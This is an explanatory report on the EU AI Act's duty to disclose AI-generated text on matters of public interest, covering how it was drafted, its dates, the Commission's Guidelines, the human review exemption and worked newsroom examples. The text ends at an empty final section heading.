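# The EU AI Act's disclosure duty for AI-generated text on matters of public interest, and how news media apply it

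## The AI Act's transparency rules and where the text duty sits

The AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It sorts AI systems by risk. Article 50 covers the risk that people will not know when they are dealing with an AI system or looking at something it made.

The second subparagraph of Article 50(4) applies to written news and comment. It requires an organisation that uses AI to generate or alter a text to disclose this if the purpose of publishing the text is to inform people about "matters of public interest" (consolidated version, European Commission's *Article 50* page). This text duty has applied since 2 August 2026. Under the review exemption, it does not apply where the text has had human review or editorial control and a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for publishing it.

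According to the European Commission's Guidelines, its official interpretation of Article 50, the article aims to reduce deception, impersonation, fraud and manipulation at scale, and to limit the damage AI output could do to democratic processes and trust (*Annex to the Communication to the Commission*, 2026). Knowing where a text came from lets people make up their own minds about it.

### Four duties and who bears them

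Article 50 contains four duties. Two fall on providers, the organisations that supply AI systems, and two on deployers, the organisations that use them.

| Provision | Who bears it | What they must do | Main exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50(1) | Provider | Design chatbots and similar systems so that people know they are dealing with AI | Cases where this is obvious |
| 50(2) | Provider | Put a machine-readable mark in AI-generated audio, images, video and text | Help with standard editing; output that does not substantially alter the input |
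| 50(3) | Deployer | Tell people when an emotion recognition or biometric categorisation system is operating on them | None beyond law enforcement |
| 50(4) | Deployer | Disclose deep fakes, and disclose AI text on matters of public interest | Lighter disclosure for deep fakes in artistic or satirical works; the review exemption for text |

Each duty also has an exception for certain uses that the law permits for detecting or prosecuting crime. For all the duties, Article 50(5) requires that people receive the information clearly and no later than their first contact with the system or its output. Under Article 50(6), other disclosure rules in EU or national law still apply, so a publisher that satisfies Article 50 may have to make further disclosures to its readers under domestic media law.

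Article 50(2) and Article 50(4) are both about telling AI output from human work. Article 50(2) covers machine-readable marks, which the provider puts in the output for software to detect, while Article 50(4) covers labels, which the deployer supplies and a reader can perceive without any tool. A newspaper therefore cannot meet its disclosure duty by relying on a watermark in its language model's output. The Commission rules this out for deep fakes in its question-and-answer page, *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*. In the Guidelines, it applies the same standard to text, so a reader must be able to notice the label without technical help or any special action.

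The exceptions also differ. The exception for standard editing appears only in Article 50(2), not in the text duty. Human review removes the need for a label but does not affect the marking requirement. An AI-drafted article that an editor has properly checked can therefore be published without a label, although the provider still had to mark the output when the model produced it.

### Why the publisher is the deployer

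Article 3(3) of the Act defines a provider as a person or organisation that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name, whether paid or free. Article 3(4) defines a deployer as a person or organisation that uses an AI system under its own authority, except for personal, non-professional purposes.

The key term in that definition is "authority", which the European Commission takes to mean responsibility for the decision to use the system and for how the organisation uses it, including its outputs. Technical control is not necessary. A publisher that rents a language model from another company is still the deployer, because the publisher decides what its newsroom does with the model. The Commission's examples of deployers include a media outlet in the Union whose editors use AI to support their coverage of current events.

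Staff journalists act under the company's instructions and control, and the Commission names them among the employees whom authorities should not treat as separate deployers. The same applies to freelancers and contractors, provided that they operate the system on the company's behalf and under its responsibility and control. In these cases, the company has the duty to disclose and can be fined for failing to do so.

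That proviso leaves the position of some freelancers unclear. Suppose a freelancer drafts an article with a private chatbot subscription and sells it to a newspaper that has no control over the freelancer's use of AI. The exclusion for personal use would not cover the freelancer, because the European Commission counts freelance activity as professional. The newspaper might not be the deployer, since under the Guidelines a company that commissions an advertisement without controlling whether or how the agency uses AI is not one. Together, these positions suggest that the freelancer is the deployer. The Commission does not apply the advertising example to journalism, though, and a publisher that sets rules for its contributors' use of AI would be more likely to count as the deployer.

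Organisations that only pass on other people's content, such as hosting services, online platforms and broadcasters in the Commission's examples, are not deployers either. A social network that carries a newspaper's post does not become the deployer of the newspaper's AI system. By the same logic, a newspaper that runs a news agency's AI-written text unchanged may not be a deployer, in which case the duty would fall on the agency. The Commission expects deployers whose content is distributed by others to take proportionate steps, for instance through contracts with distributors, so that the label still reaches the audience.

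A deployer established outside the Union must comply if it foresees that people in the Union will use the output, for example because it directs or authorises distribution there. It need not comply if the content arrives through channels it could neither foresee nor control.

A publisher also becomes a provider if it trains an existing model further on its archive and puts the resulting system into service under its own name. It must then ensure that the system's output carries machine-readable marks, and if the system answers readers' questions directly, Article 50(1) applies as well.

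### How text entered the law

The Commission's original proposal contained no duty to disclose AI-generated text. The Council of the European Union's negotiating note, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), dates the proposal to 21 April 2021. The disclosure rule, then numbered Article 52(3), covered image, audio and video deep fakes. The Japan Times (2023) found the word "chatbot" only once in the proposal's 108 pages. The Council, in which the national governments sit, also left text out of the position it adopted on 6 December 2022, days after the launch of ChatGPT.

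Parliament had been considering AI-generated text for longer, and at first it considered much stricter rules than a label. *The Draft Report for the Artificial Intelligence Act*, by Rosenauer, summarises the committee draft of 20 April 2022, which would have classed as high-risk AI systems that produce text meant to pass for human writing, such as news articles and novels. High-risk status brings the Act's most demanding requirements for systems it does not ban. According to a PYMNTS report based on Euractiv's coverage, the two members steering the bill, Brando Benifei and Dragoș Tudorache, were still proposing that status in February 2023 for AI text that readers could mistake for human work.

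The review exemption seems to have originated in this high-risk debate. An essay titled *No, the EU is not regulating AI by outrage* reproduces an amendment that would have put generators of news articles, opinion pieces and scientific papers on the high-risk list. The amendment exempted systems used only for content that a human reviews and for whose publication someone in the Union "is liable or holds editorial responsibility". Today's exemption also combines human review with editorial responsibility, but it applies to the disclosure duty rather than the high-risk list.

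Parliament's final position, of 14 June 2023, added the word "text" to the deep-fake duty in the disclosure article. That duty applied to content that would falsely appear authentic and that showed people saying or doing things they had not said or done, without their consent. But Parliament's definition of a deep fake, which Knowledge Ecology International's *New EU AI legislation* reprints beside the duty, listed only audio, images and video. An invented interview would probably have needed a label under this version, but an accurate AI-written report on a town council's budget would not, because it would not attribute to anyone words they had not said. Parliament's version had an exception for freedom of expression but none for editorial review.

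The present rule took shape in the trilogues, the closed negotiations between Parliament, Council and Commission. A Council table of 1 December 2023 compares the competing versions. Its draft agreement column moves text out of the deep-fake duty into its own subparagraph, with the public-interest test and the review exemption worded almost exactly as they are now. The row is marked "G" for a green line, meaning agreed text. In a note of 28 November, the Council's presidency had already referred to its request that member states confirm the green lines in Article 52. The text duty therefore appears to have been settled before the last round of political talks opened on 6 December.

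The table corrects an earlier version, which it also prints. In that version, the exemption applied where someone "is liable or holds editorial responsibility", the same phrase as in the high-risk amendment. The match is good evidence that the drafters borrowed the exemption from the earlier debate. The corrected version drops "is liable or", so liability alone no longer satisfies the wording.

It is harder to establish why the drafters exempted reviewed text, since the table gives no reasons. Under Recital 134, one of the explanatory paragraphs at the head of the Act, deployers should disclose deep fakes clearly and distinguishably, according to the excerpt in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*. The recital also describes a similar duty for text as appropriate and repeats the exemption without justifying it. The best clue is that the drafters replaced the old exception for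 freedom of expression with the review exemption, which suggests that they saw it as the press's share of that protection. They may also have considered a label less necessary when someone has checked the text and takes responsibility for it. The two explanations are compatible, and the surviving documents don't show which is right.

### Dates, the Guidelines and the Code of Practice

The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and Article 50 began to apply on 2 August 2026. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed part of the Act's timetable. The Commission proposed it in November 2025, and it took effect on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

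The Omnibus postponed the main requirements for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, but its relief for Article 50 was far narrower. Article 111(4), added by the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), gave providers until 2 December 2026 to comply with the marking duty in Article 50(2) if their generative systems were on the market before 2 August 2026. The stated reason was to let them adapt without disrupting the market. Systems that came onto the market later had no grace period.

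Deployers got no extension. Between 2 August and 2 December 2026, a publisher could therefore have to label AI-generated text even though the tool's provider did not yet have to mark it. The European Commission does not require deployers, including publishers, to label content generated before 2 August 2026, but it encourages them to do so where they can.

Two documents help with applying the text duty, but neither has the force of the Act. The Guidelines are non-binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the law firm Stephenson Harwood, in its *EU AI Act Update*, expects the Guidelines to shape how national authorities enforce the rules, and under Article 99(1) of the Act, member states must take the Commission's guidelines into account when implementing their penalty rules.

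On 20 July 2026 the Commission approved the content of the draft Guidelines, which would apply only after formal adoption, once the translations were ready, according to the European Commission's *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026). The Commission's page for its *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026), last updated on 5 November 2026, describes them as adopted and offers them in every official EU language except Romanian. The timing makes little difference to publishers, because the text duty applied from 2 August regardless of the Guidelines' status.

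The Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content, published on 10 June 2026, is voluntary, and providers and deployers can sign it and use it to show that they comply. The Commission and the AI Board, a body of member-state representatives, have assessed it as adequate, but under recital 41 of the Omnibus such codes have "limited legal effect" and signatories are not presumed to comply with the law.

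## Which published texts must be disclosed

The duty covers a text that meets four conditions: an AI system generated or manipulated it, someone has published it, it aims to inform the public, and its subject is a matter of public interest. The European Commission interprets each condition in its *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026). A text that fails any one of them needs no label under the text duty, even if no human reviewed it, so the review exemption matters only for texts that meet all four.

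### Generated or manipulated by AI

Not all software that writes sentences is an AI system. In its discussion of chatbots, the European Commission excludes simple rule-based replies, such as traditional out-of-office emails, from the definition. A program that inserts the final score of a match into a fixed sentence works in much the same way, so its output would probably need no label.

The Commission also says the marking duty in Article 50(2) does not apply to the results of simple data processing or to displays that only select, rank or arrange existing content. These exclusions cover a league table or a list of share prices, but not a match report that a language model writes from the same figures, because the report is new text.

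Generation means producing new material, for instance from a prompt, and manipulation means altering existing material, whether a person or a machine made it. AI need not have written the whole text. One of the Commission's examples of text that needs a label is a lifestyle article in which AI manipulated only some parts, so a reporter's story with a single AI-written background paragraph can also meet the condition.

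It is less clear how small an alteration can be and still count as manipulation. Article 50(4) has no counterpart to the exception for standard editing, so on a literal reading, a newspaper that ran an AI spell-check over a reporter's article would have manipulated the text.

Running an AI spell-check after an editor has approved a text probably does not end the review exemption. The European Commission warns publishers that a "substantive AI intervention" after approval does end it, and the word "substantive" would be unnecessary if a spell-check had the same effect. The disclosure duty is also meant to keep readers from being misled about who wrote an article, and correcting commas does not mislead them.

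Text that is exempt from marking under Article 50(2) can still fall under the text duty, as is the case with AI translation. In its draft Guidelines of May 2026, the European Commission (2026) listed AI translations among the changes that providers must mark. The final version lists them under standard editing and minor alterations, so providers need not mark them. Yet the Commission also gives an AI-supported translation of a human-written article as an example of text that qualifies for the review exemption once a person has reviewed the translation, and it would not need that exemption if it were outside the text duty.

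A publisher that machine-translates its political coverage and posts the result unread should therefore label it. The Commission may only have meant to illustrate adequate review, but relying on that reading would be risky. Some secondary accounts are out of date on this point. Orrick's *EU AI Act* (2026), a law firm's 14 August chart of the rules, still lists translations among the changes that providers must mark, as the draft did.

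The European Commission requires a mark where AI paraphrases or rewrites a text in a way that changes its "style, structure and meaning" beyond minor correction. As part of its general definition, however, it says that a material change affecting meaning, style or intent already goes beyond standard editing. A tool that rewrites a court report for younger readers might change the style throughout but keep every fact, and so meet the second test but not the first. The first test appears only in an example, so the rewritten report is better treated as manipulated.

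Peterka & Partners, a law firm, makes a similar distinction for press releases under Article 50(2). Using AI to proofread a finished release may count as standard editing, but using it to write a new one from internal materials, or to substantially rewrite an old one, generally does not.

The Commission does not say whether AI-suggested headlines must be disclosed. It excludes very short outputs, such as single words and image captions, from the marking duty. The disclosure duty for text depends on whether a short text materially communicates knowledge, opinions or facts. A headline such as "Council votes to close library" does, unlike the label "Analysis" above an article, and some readers will read only the headline. If an editor picks that headline from a list of AI suggestions and checks it against the article, the review exemption should cover it. But if software tests several AI headlines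 on readers and automatically installs the most popular one, the publisher has put out unreviewed AI text.

The table below compares the two duties. The middle column follows the Commission's examples. The last column is partly inference, because the Commission gives no equivalent list for the text duty. Its entries are for text that meets the other three conditions.

| Use of AI | Must the provider mark the output? | Does the text duty apply if nobody reviews the result? |
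|---|---|---|
| Correcting spelling and grammar | No | Probably not |
| Minor polishing that leaves substance and style alone | No | Probably not |
| Transcribing an interview | No | Unclear |
| Translating an article | No | Probably |
| Writing a headline | Not if it is very short | Probably, if the headline itself informs |
| Summarising an article | Yes | Yes |
| Rewriting that changes style, structure and meaning | Yes | Yes |

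### Published

A text counts as published when it is open to "an indeterminate, fairly large number of unrelated, potential readers". The European Commission bases this definition, by analogy, on Court of Justice judgments about broadcasting and copyright. The readers need not read the text at the same time, so a page that people find one by one over several years still counts. An article behind a paywall also counts if anyone who buys a subscription can read it.

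Private correspondence, texts on a company's internal network and messages in a small, closed chat group do not count as published. The Commission also excludes regulatory advice that a consultant has altered with AI for a client.

A newsletter that any member of the public can sign up for is published if its potential readership is fairly large. A briefing that a specialist publisher writes for six named clients probably isn't. The number of people who open the email should matter less than who could have received it, since the test refers to potential readers.

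It is harder to tell whether the duty covers personalised newsletters, such as a morning summary that a newspaper's system writes separately for each subscriber, based on what that person usually reads. Each text has only one reader, even if thousands of people receive the newsletter. The closest of the Commission's examples is a chatbot's news summary that only the user who prompted it can see, which falls outside the duty. The comparison is imperfect because the subscriber asked for a newsletter rather than that particular text, and the newspaper chose to send it. If the system assembles each edition from a common stock of AI-written paragraphs, those paragraphs reach an indeterminate readership and the duty should apply to them.

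The same distinction matters for the AI summaries that search engines show beside their results. A summary generated for one person's query resembles the chatbot example. If the search company stores a summary and shows it to everyone who types the same words, the summary seems to be published, because many people can read it in succession. The search company would then be the deployer, because it decided to use AI for this purpose. A newspaper whose reporting the system summarised would not be a deployer, because it has no authority over the system.

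In the Commission's first example of text that needs a label, a newspaper publishes on its website an AI-generated summary of a human-written article about a town council's decision. The summary must be labelled unless it meets the review exemption. The article needs no label because a person wrote it.

### Aimed at informing the public

The European Commission asks whether the text is intended to communicate "knowledge, opinions or facts". Because this includes opinions, the test covers editorials, columns and reviews as well as news. A newspaper that has AI write an editorial on a tax reform cannot avoid the duty by arguing that the piece is comment rather than information.

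The European Commission's draft had a wider exclusion, which covered any text with an entirely different objective, such as entertainment. Its example was AI-generated novels or poems "in any genre". In the final Guidelines, the Commission removed the reference to entertainment, narrowed the example to fantasy novels, and replaced the old exclusion with the one for short texts that communicate nothing of substance. Orrick still reports the entertainment exclusion as current.

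After the change, a publisher can no longer treat a text as exempt just because it is entertaining. A celebrity interview about addiction treatment both entertains and informs, and a quiz about election candidates might too. The duty still applies only to texts that aim to inform, which most horoscopes and short stories do not.

The Act's lighter disclosure rule for satirical deep fakes covers only images, audio and video, not text. An AI-written column mocking a minister's housing policy expresses an opinion about politics, so the publisher must label it in full if nobody has reviewed it. This probably matters little in practice, since few newspapers would publish satire about a minister without an editor reading it first.

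Most advertising does not meet this condition or the next. The European Commission excludes AI-altered text in a company's advertisements and product descriptions, unless it makes claims about matters such as health, consumer safety or sustainability. The duty therefore doesn't cover an advertisement praising a sofa's comfort, but it may cover one claiming that the sofa's manufacture is carbon-neutral. The same would apply to sponsored articles in a newspaper. Whoever controlled the use of AI is responsible, which could be the advertiser, its agency or the newspaper's commercial department.

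### On a matter of public interest

A matter of public interest is one that is relevant to society at large and merits public debate or scrutiny. It can be local, national, European or international. The European Commission lists these subjects:

- politics and the democratic process
- government and public services
- the courts and law enforcement
- fundamental rights
- public security
- public health
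- the environment
- the safety of consumers
- economic, financial, political, scientific or cultural developments that the public may debate

The last entry covers the most texts. Greenberg Traurig's *Deepfakes, Chatbots, AI-Generated Text* (2026), a law firm's commentary on the May draft, already called the definition broad, and the final version is broader. The European Commission at first required an economic or cultural development to have "potentially important public implications", but now requires only that people may debate it. The final list also adds politics, public security and financial developments by name.

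The list covers nearly all of a general newspaper's news and comment, including politics, crime, courts, business, health, science and the environment. Much arts coverage also counts as cultural development. The material left out is mostly crosswords, horoscopes, television listings, recipes and serialised fiction. Lifestyle articles can also fall within the duty. One of the Commission's examples is an article on a lifestyle website comparing how different diets affect a disease in middle-aged women. In the draft, the same example concerned an academic paper.

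The Commission's broad reading of "matters of public interest" is open to a reasonable objection. The Act covers only text that informs the public on such matters, and if anything people might debate qualifies, that limit excludes hardly anything. The Court of Justice is not bound by the Commission's Guidelines and could adopt a narrower reading. Until it rules, a publisher that reads the condition more narrowly risks that the national authority will follow the Commission.

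Automated sports reports are the best candidates for a narrower reading. Sport is not on the list, and a routine account of a fourth-division match hardly merits public scrutiny. A report on doping, crowd violence or public money for a stadium is different. Newsrooms usually set up automation for a whole competition rather than deciding match by match, so a system that has produced harmless reports all season may then describe a match abandoned after racist abuse. A publisher that runs such a service without review would do better to label all of its reports, or to have the system hold back those on unusual matches for an editor.

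Market reports are more clearly covered. The list now includes financial developments, and the Commission gives the example of AI-altered corporate reports with investor information on a listed company's website. If one company's report to investors is a matter of public interest, an AI-written account of why bank shares fell across Europe should be too. A bare table of closing prices would still not be covered, because no AI wrote or altered it.

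The duty covers a meteorological institute's AI-generated social media post that warns of a storm and advises people how to prepare. The Commission does not mention ordinary forecasts. A forecast of "sunny, 21 degrees" is unlikely to be a subject of public debate, but a forecast of a third week of extreme heat could be.

The duty extends beyond the press to companies, public bodies, research centres and authors who publish AI-generated text that informs the public. The European Commission lists an AI-generated, self-published book on climate change as an example of text that does not qualify for the review exemption, so it considers the book subject to the duty.

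### Publishers abroad, platforms and private writers

The duty applies to foreign publishers that foresee readers in the Union, so it clearly covers an American newspaper that sells subscriptions in Germany or produces a European edition.

It is less clear whether the duty covers a small American newspaper that has an open website but doesn't seek European readers. The European Commission says that one way a deployer directs or authorises distribution in the Union is by "posting deep fakes on the globally accessible internet". If the same holds for text, almost any news site that Europeans can open is covered. The exclusion for content that arrives through unforeseeable channels would then be narrow. It would mostly help a publisher that blocks European visitors but whose article someone else copies to a site they can read.

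The parenthesis mentions only deep fakes, so it may not settle the matter for text. Peterka & Partners advise anyone with global campaigns or publicly available content to assess territorial scope explicitly. A publisher with a real European readership is safer assuming that the duty applies.

A platform that only carries other people's text is not a deployer, because it has no authority over the AI. Adding its own label to a user's post does not change this. Article 50(4) does not require such a platform to remove unlabelled text, but the Commission strongly encourages platforms to preserve publishers' labels. The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, may impose other obligations.

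When a platform itself uses AI to produce text, it becomes the deployer for that text. This applies to a social network that has a model write a public summary of the day's main stories, and to a news aggregator that uses AI to rewrite publishers' headlines. Neither can defend itself by pointing out that other people reported the underlying news.

The final Guidelines also omit a footnote from the draft that limited the exception for purely personal use. In that footnote, the European Commission had ruled out the exception for any text that was published, informative and on a matter of public interest. An unpaid blogger who used AI to write about the local council would have had to label the posts. Such a blogger can now argue that the exception applies. The argument fails if the blog regularly earns money, and it is weaker if the blogger writes on behalf of a party or campaign group.

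The exception is also relevant to readers' letters. A retired teacher who drafts a letter to the editor with a chatbot is using AI privately, and the newspaper that prints the letter did not control that use, so neither seems to have to label the letter under the Act. The newspaper may have its own rules on what it accepts.

The law-enforcement exception covers texts such as an AI-generated police warning about a terrorist threat, where the law authorises that use.

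### Texts written before 2 August 2026

On its question-and-answer page, the European Commission says that content generated before 2 August 2026 "does not need to be labelled retroactively". This seems to conflict with the Commission's Guidelines, which Peterka & Partners read as requiring a label on AI text written before that date and published on or after it.

Under the European Commission's Guidelines, a deep fake created before 2 August needs no label, whenever it is published. For text, the publication date also matters. A text that AI generated or altered before 2 August needs no label if it was also published before then, but if it was published on or after that date, it needs one unless the usual exemption applies.

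| AI generated or altered the text | Publication | Label needed, unless an exemption applies? |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2 August 2026 | Before 2 August 2026 | No |
| Before 2 August 2026 | On or after 2 August 2026 | Yes |
| On or after 2 August 2026 | On or after 2 August 2026 | Yes |

The two statements are compatible if "retroactively" means after publication. Labelling an article that has been online since May is then retroactive, but labelling one on the day it first appears is not, even if a model wrote the draft months earlier. The question-and-answer page is a simplified account for all kinds of content, and where it is looser than the Guidelines, a publisher should follow the Guidelines. The Guidelines' reading also fits the Act better, since the text duty in Article 50(4) applies to text that is "published".

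The publication date counts, even for material that newsrooms prepare in advance. If a newspaper used AI in June 2026 to draft an obituary of a former prime minister and publishes it in December, the December date applies. An editor will normally have reviewed such an obituary, so it may need no label. Automatically written guides to local schools, held back for the new term and never checked, would need one.

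It is unsettled whether a text published before the deadline needs a label when it is republished afterwards. An AI-written explainer from June that stays at its original web address needs none. If the newspaper sends the same text out in an October newsletter, this could count as a new publication, or the text could count as already published. The first view seems closer to the purpose of the rule, because the October readers are seeing the text for the first time. If AI has substantially updated the explainer in the meantime, the new version clearly needs a label or a proper review.

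Publishers do not have to search their archives. In the draft Guidelines, the European Commission encouraged deployers to label all kinds of older AI content voluntarily. In the final version, it encourages this for deep fakes, and even there it does not expect disproportionate efforts such as auditing existing databases.

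## What counts as human review or editorial control

The review exemption applies only if a text has undergone human review or editorial control and someone is responsible for its publication. A newspaper that takes full responsibility for a text therefore still has to label it if none of its staff examined it.

An established newspaper nearly always has a responsible publisher, so its exemption usually depends on what its staff did with the text. Article 50(4) requires "a process of human review or editorial control". The Act defines neither term, so the working definitions come from the Guidelines.

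### Knowledge and authority

The European Commission defines human review as a deliberate examination of a text's substance by one or more people with knowledge and professional judgement about its subject. Its examples are academic peer review and "professional validation chains", which presumably means specialists approving a document in turn. The review must include at least a fact-check.

Editorial control is control that a responsible editor or editorial body exercises in practice. The editor must have the authority to approve, alter or reject the text on substantive grounds, including factual accuracy and the reliability of sources.

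Suppose a newspaper has AI draft an article about measles and sends it to a virologist, who can find the mistakes but has no say in whether the piece is printed. The virologist is doing review. A night editor who knows no virology exercises editorial control by cutting a claim because its source is weak, with the power to hold back the whole article. Allowing editorial control as an alternative to review helps general newsrooms, where an editor may handle a bank merger, a murder trial and a heatwave in one evening without being a specialist in any of them.

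Human review requires fact-checking at a minimum. For editorial control, fact-checking is one of the grounds on which the editor must be able to intervene. Read literally, an editor could exercise control over an AI-drafted editorial by reworking its argument and trusting a colleague's figures, but the same work would not count as review. The difference is probably small in practice. Approving a text without engaging with its substance doesn't count as editorial control either, and it is hard to engage with the substance of a news report without asking whether it is true.

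Before the Guidelines, the law firm Taylor Wessing thought editorial control implied more substantive engagement with the content than human review. It also thought that responsibility for reviewed text often stays inside the organisation, for instance with compliance staff, whereas editorial control brings legal responsibility for the publication. The Commission did not adopt this ranking. Both routes now require engagement with the substance, and review is, if anything, stricter because of the fact-check. Responsibility is a separate requirement for both. This fits the Act better, because if editorial control already included legal responsibility, the Act's separate responsibility requirement would add nothing for text under editorial control.

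Reviewers do not have to be journalists. The European Commission accepts review by a public official who approves an AI-generated safety warning, and by compliance staff who check a listed company's AI-generated sustainability report. Its definition does not require a second person either. A reporter who has AI draft a story from notes and then checks each claim against them seems to count as a reviewer, provided the reporter knows the subject. The self-published climate book in the Guidelines does not qualify because no competent person reviewed it, so review by a competent author might be enough. A second reader is still safer, since peer review and validation chains both involve someone other than the author.

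The definition of review also has a gap, because it requires an examination but does not require anyone to act on the result. If the virologist lists six errors and the newspaper prints the article unchanged, the text still meets the definition. A market surveillance authority, the national body that supervises compliance, would be unlikely to accept this, because the review did not protect readers from the errors. A publisher can close the gap by giving someone the power to hold the text until the errors are corrected. That person then also exercises editorial control.

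The fact-check minimum does not appear in the Act, so a publisher could challenge it before the Court of Justice. The publisher could argue that an editor who reads a text attentively has reviewed it in the ordinary sense of the word, even without verifying its claims. The European Commission could reasonably answer that the review exemption should be read narrowly because it deprives people of transparency. The Commission already gives this reason on its question-and-answer page for a narrow reading of the exception for obvious chatbots. The publisher could reply that the review exemption, unlike the one for chatbots, also protects press freedom.

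### Checks that do not count

The European Commission lists checks that cannot satisfy the condition:

- superficial, purely formal or procedural checks, such as correcting spelling and grammar
- the mere existence of an editorial policy
- automated review
- cursory approval by a reviewer or editor who does not engage with the substance

A newsroom's published promise that "a human checks everything" therefore does not by itself exempt a text from the disclosure duty. The promise is relevant only if someone actually checked that text.

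In the Commission's example of automated review, a second AI system reviews and edits articles, and a human editor then makes a superficial grammar check. These articles need a label. The Guidelines don't forbid software that helps a human reviewer, for example by highlighting each figure in a draft and showing the source beside it. But the reviewer has to judge whether each figure is right, and accepting every result the software offers without doing so would be automated review.

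Cursory approval is harder to recognise, because an editor who only scrolls through a draft before pressing "publish" can appear to have reviewed it. The law firm DLA Piper offers a more detailed test in *Show your work* (2026). A reviewer must understand the subject, have enough time and information to check the text properly, and be free in practice to alter or refuse it. The firm attributes this test to the Guidelines, but the Commission's passage on the exemption mentions neither time nor information, and it treats authority as part of editorial control rather than review. The test is still sound practical advice, since an editor with thirty seconds and no source material cannot do more than a cursory check.

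### AI changes after sign-off

The check has to come before publication. The Act exempts text that "has undergone" review or control, and readers must get any label no later than their first exposure to the text. Signatories to the voluntary Code of Practice likewise commit to policies for review or control "prior to publication" (Munch, 2026, *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*). A newsroom that publishes AI summaries immediately and has an editor read them an hour later must therefore label them for that hour. After a proper review, it could probably remove the label, because the text then meets the conditions for the exemption. The Guidelines do not discuss this case.

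A text keeps its exemption only if a human has what DLA Piper calls "the last substantive word". If AI modifies, supplements or reformulates the text after editorial sign-off, the European Commission treats the result as AI-generated or manipulated. Any "substantive AI intervention" at that stage voids the exemption.

Even a newspaper that bans its reporters from drafting with AI may publish AI-manipulated text, if a tool rewrites articles for younger readers after an editor has approved them. Before relying on the exemption, a publisher needs to know what its software does to an article after approval.

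**Automatic summaries.** If the publishing system writes a three-point summary as soon as an editor approves an article, the editor has not seen the summary, so it needs a label or a check of its own. The human-written article needs neither, since the Commission treats the two as separate texts. If the AI instead adds a background paragraph to the article, the article has changed and loses its exemption. The simplest remedy is to generate the summary before approval, so that the editor can check both together.

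An editor can approve five AI-written headlines and let software show readers whichever attracts the most clicks. Choosing between approved headlines creates no new text, so the exemption should still apply, even if the software is an AI system. The exemption may not cover a sixth headline that the system writes when the first five perform badly. A new headline can change what readers take from the article, so it can be a substantive change even if it is only eight words long.

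According to Labrador CMS, a supplier of newsroom software, a review of the original does not cover its translation, and each language version needs its own substantive human check. The Commission's own example of an exempt translation is also one that a human has reviewed. A publisher would therefore have only a weak case that the original approval carries over, even if it argued that translating after sign-off is not a substantive intervention because providers need not mark translations.

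A publisher can regain a lost exemption by having the altered article reviewed again, since a new review can exempt it like any other AI-manipulated text. If the software shows what changed, the reviewer can presumably concentrate on those passages. Otherwise, the reviewer should reread the whole text, because a model instructed to shorten one paragraph may also alter another.

### One summary, four outcomes

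The following example is an invented illustration. It builds on the European Commission's example of the AI-summarised council story.

A reporter writes, correctly, that the council voted by 14 to 11 to hold a consultation on closing the library, with a final decision due in March. The newspaper's AI system summarises the article: "The council has voted to close the town library. The motion passed by 14 votes to 11." The publishing company holds editorial responsibility in all four versions.

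| What happens to the summary | Label due? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| (a) The system publishes it automatically | Yes | Nobody has examined it |
| (b) A sub-editor checks its spelling and grammar, then publishes it | Yes | The check was formal and did not touch the substance |
| (c) An editor compares it with the article, corrects it and approves it | No | A person with knowledge of the story has checked its facts, and the publisher is responsible |
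| (d) The editor does the same, and AI then rewrites the summary as a phone alert | Yes, unless an editor checks the alert | AI made a substantive change after sign-off |

The sub-editor in (b) finds no spelling mistakes and so passes a false statement. The editor in (c) notices that the council voted for a consultation, not a closure, and changes the first sentence to "The council will consult residents on closing the town library." Comparing the summary with the article works as a fact-check here because the reporter's article is reliable. If the article were unchecked AI text, the comparison would only show that the two texts agreed.

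In (d), the AI turns the corrected summary into "Town library to close after 14–11 vote", which reintroduces the mistake. The editor approved the corrected summary, which the phone's owner never sees. The label would be due even if the alert were accurate, because the text duty depends on how a text was produced and who checked it. If the AI had only removed a stray space, the exemption would probably still apply.

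### From the May draft to the final text

The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations*, which it put out for consultation in May 2026, already contained both definitions in nearly their present form. The draft also ruled out spelling checks, cursory approval and the mere existence of a policy. Greenberg Traurig called the draft a narrow interpretation of the exemption. The final text is even narrower about what counts as a check, but it gives media companies more reassurance about their existing routines.

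| Point | Draft | Final text | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the reviewer must have | Relevant "competence" and professional judgement | Relevant "knowledge" and professional judgement | Slightly softer |
| Fact-checking as part of human review | Not mentioned | A minimum requirement | Stricter |
| Automated review | Fails in one example | Fails as a general rule | Clearer |
| Substantive AI changes after sign-off | No rule | They void the exemption | Stricter |
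| Existing procedures of media companies | No specific provision | Media companies may rely on them | Softer for the media |
| Examples of exempt text | Newspaper article, academic blog, safety warning | Also a summary, a translation and a sustainability report | Clearer |
| Examples of text that fails | Unreviewed policy website, articles reviewed by AI | Also a self-published book | Clearer |

The fact-check requirement is the most demanding addition for everyday work. The European Commission's draft mentioned fact-checking only in its definition of editorial control, so a specialist could have met the definition of review by reading an AI-written article closely and finding it plausible. The final text also requires the specialist to check that the article is accurate.

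The change from "competence" to "knowledge" is smaller. Greenberg Traurig had understood the draft to require a person with "relevant expertise", and a cautious publisher might have concluded that only a doctor could review a medical story. "Knowledge" more easily includes a health reporter who has worked on the subject for ten years but has no medical degree. Neither version specifies how much knowledge is enough.

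The Commission kept almost everything in the draft on this point. It retained all the examples, adding to some, and still rules out the same checks. It also moved the reference to professional standards closer to a rule of evidence. Under the draft, deployers could "also rely" on such standards where relevant and appropriate. Under the final text, they may rely on them to demonstrate that they meet the two conditions.

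Under the new provision for the media, the definitions apply without prejudice to media companies' existing review procedures and professional standards. A newspaper might use this to argue that it need not fact-check every AI text if its normal procedure for the same kind of text has no such step. That argument has limits, because the European Commission says that superficial checks and cursory approval "cannot fulfil" the conditions, and it makes no exception there for the media. A newspaper that has always published match reports after a quick spelling check can't count that check as human review just because it is an established procedure.

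### High volume, sampling, templates and translations

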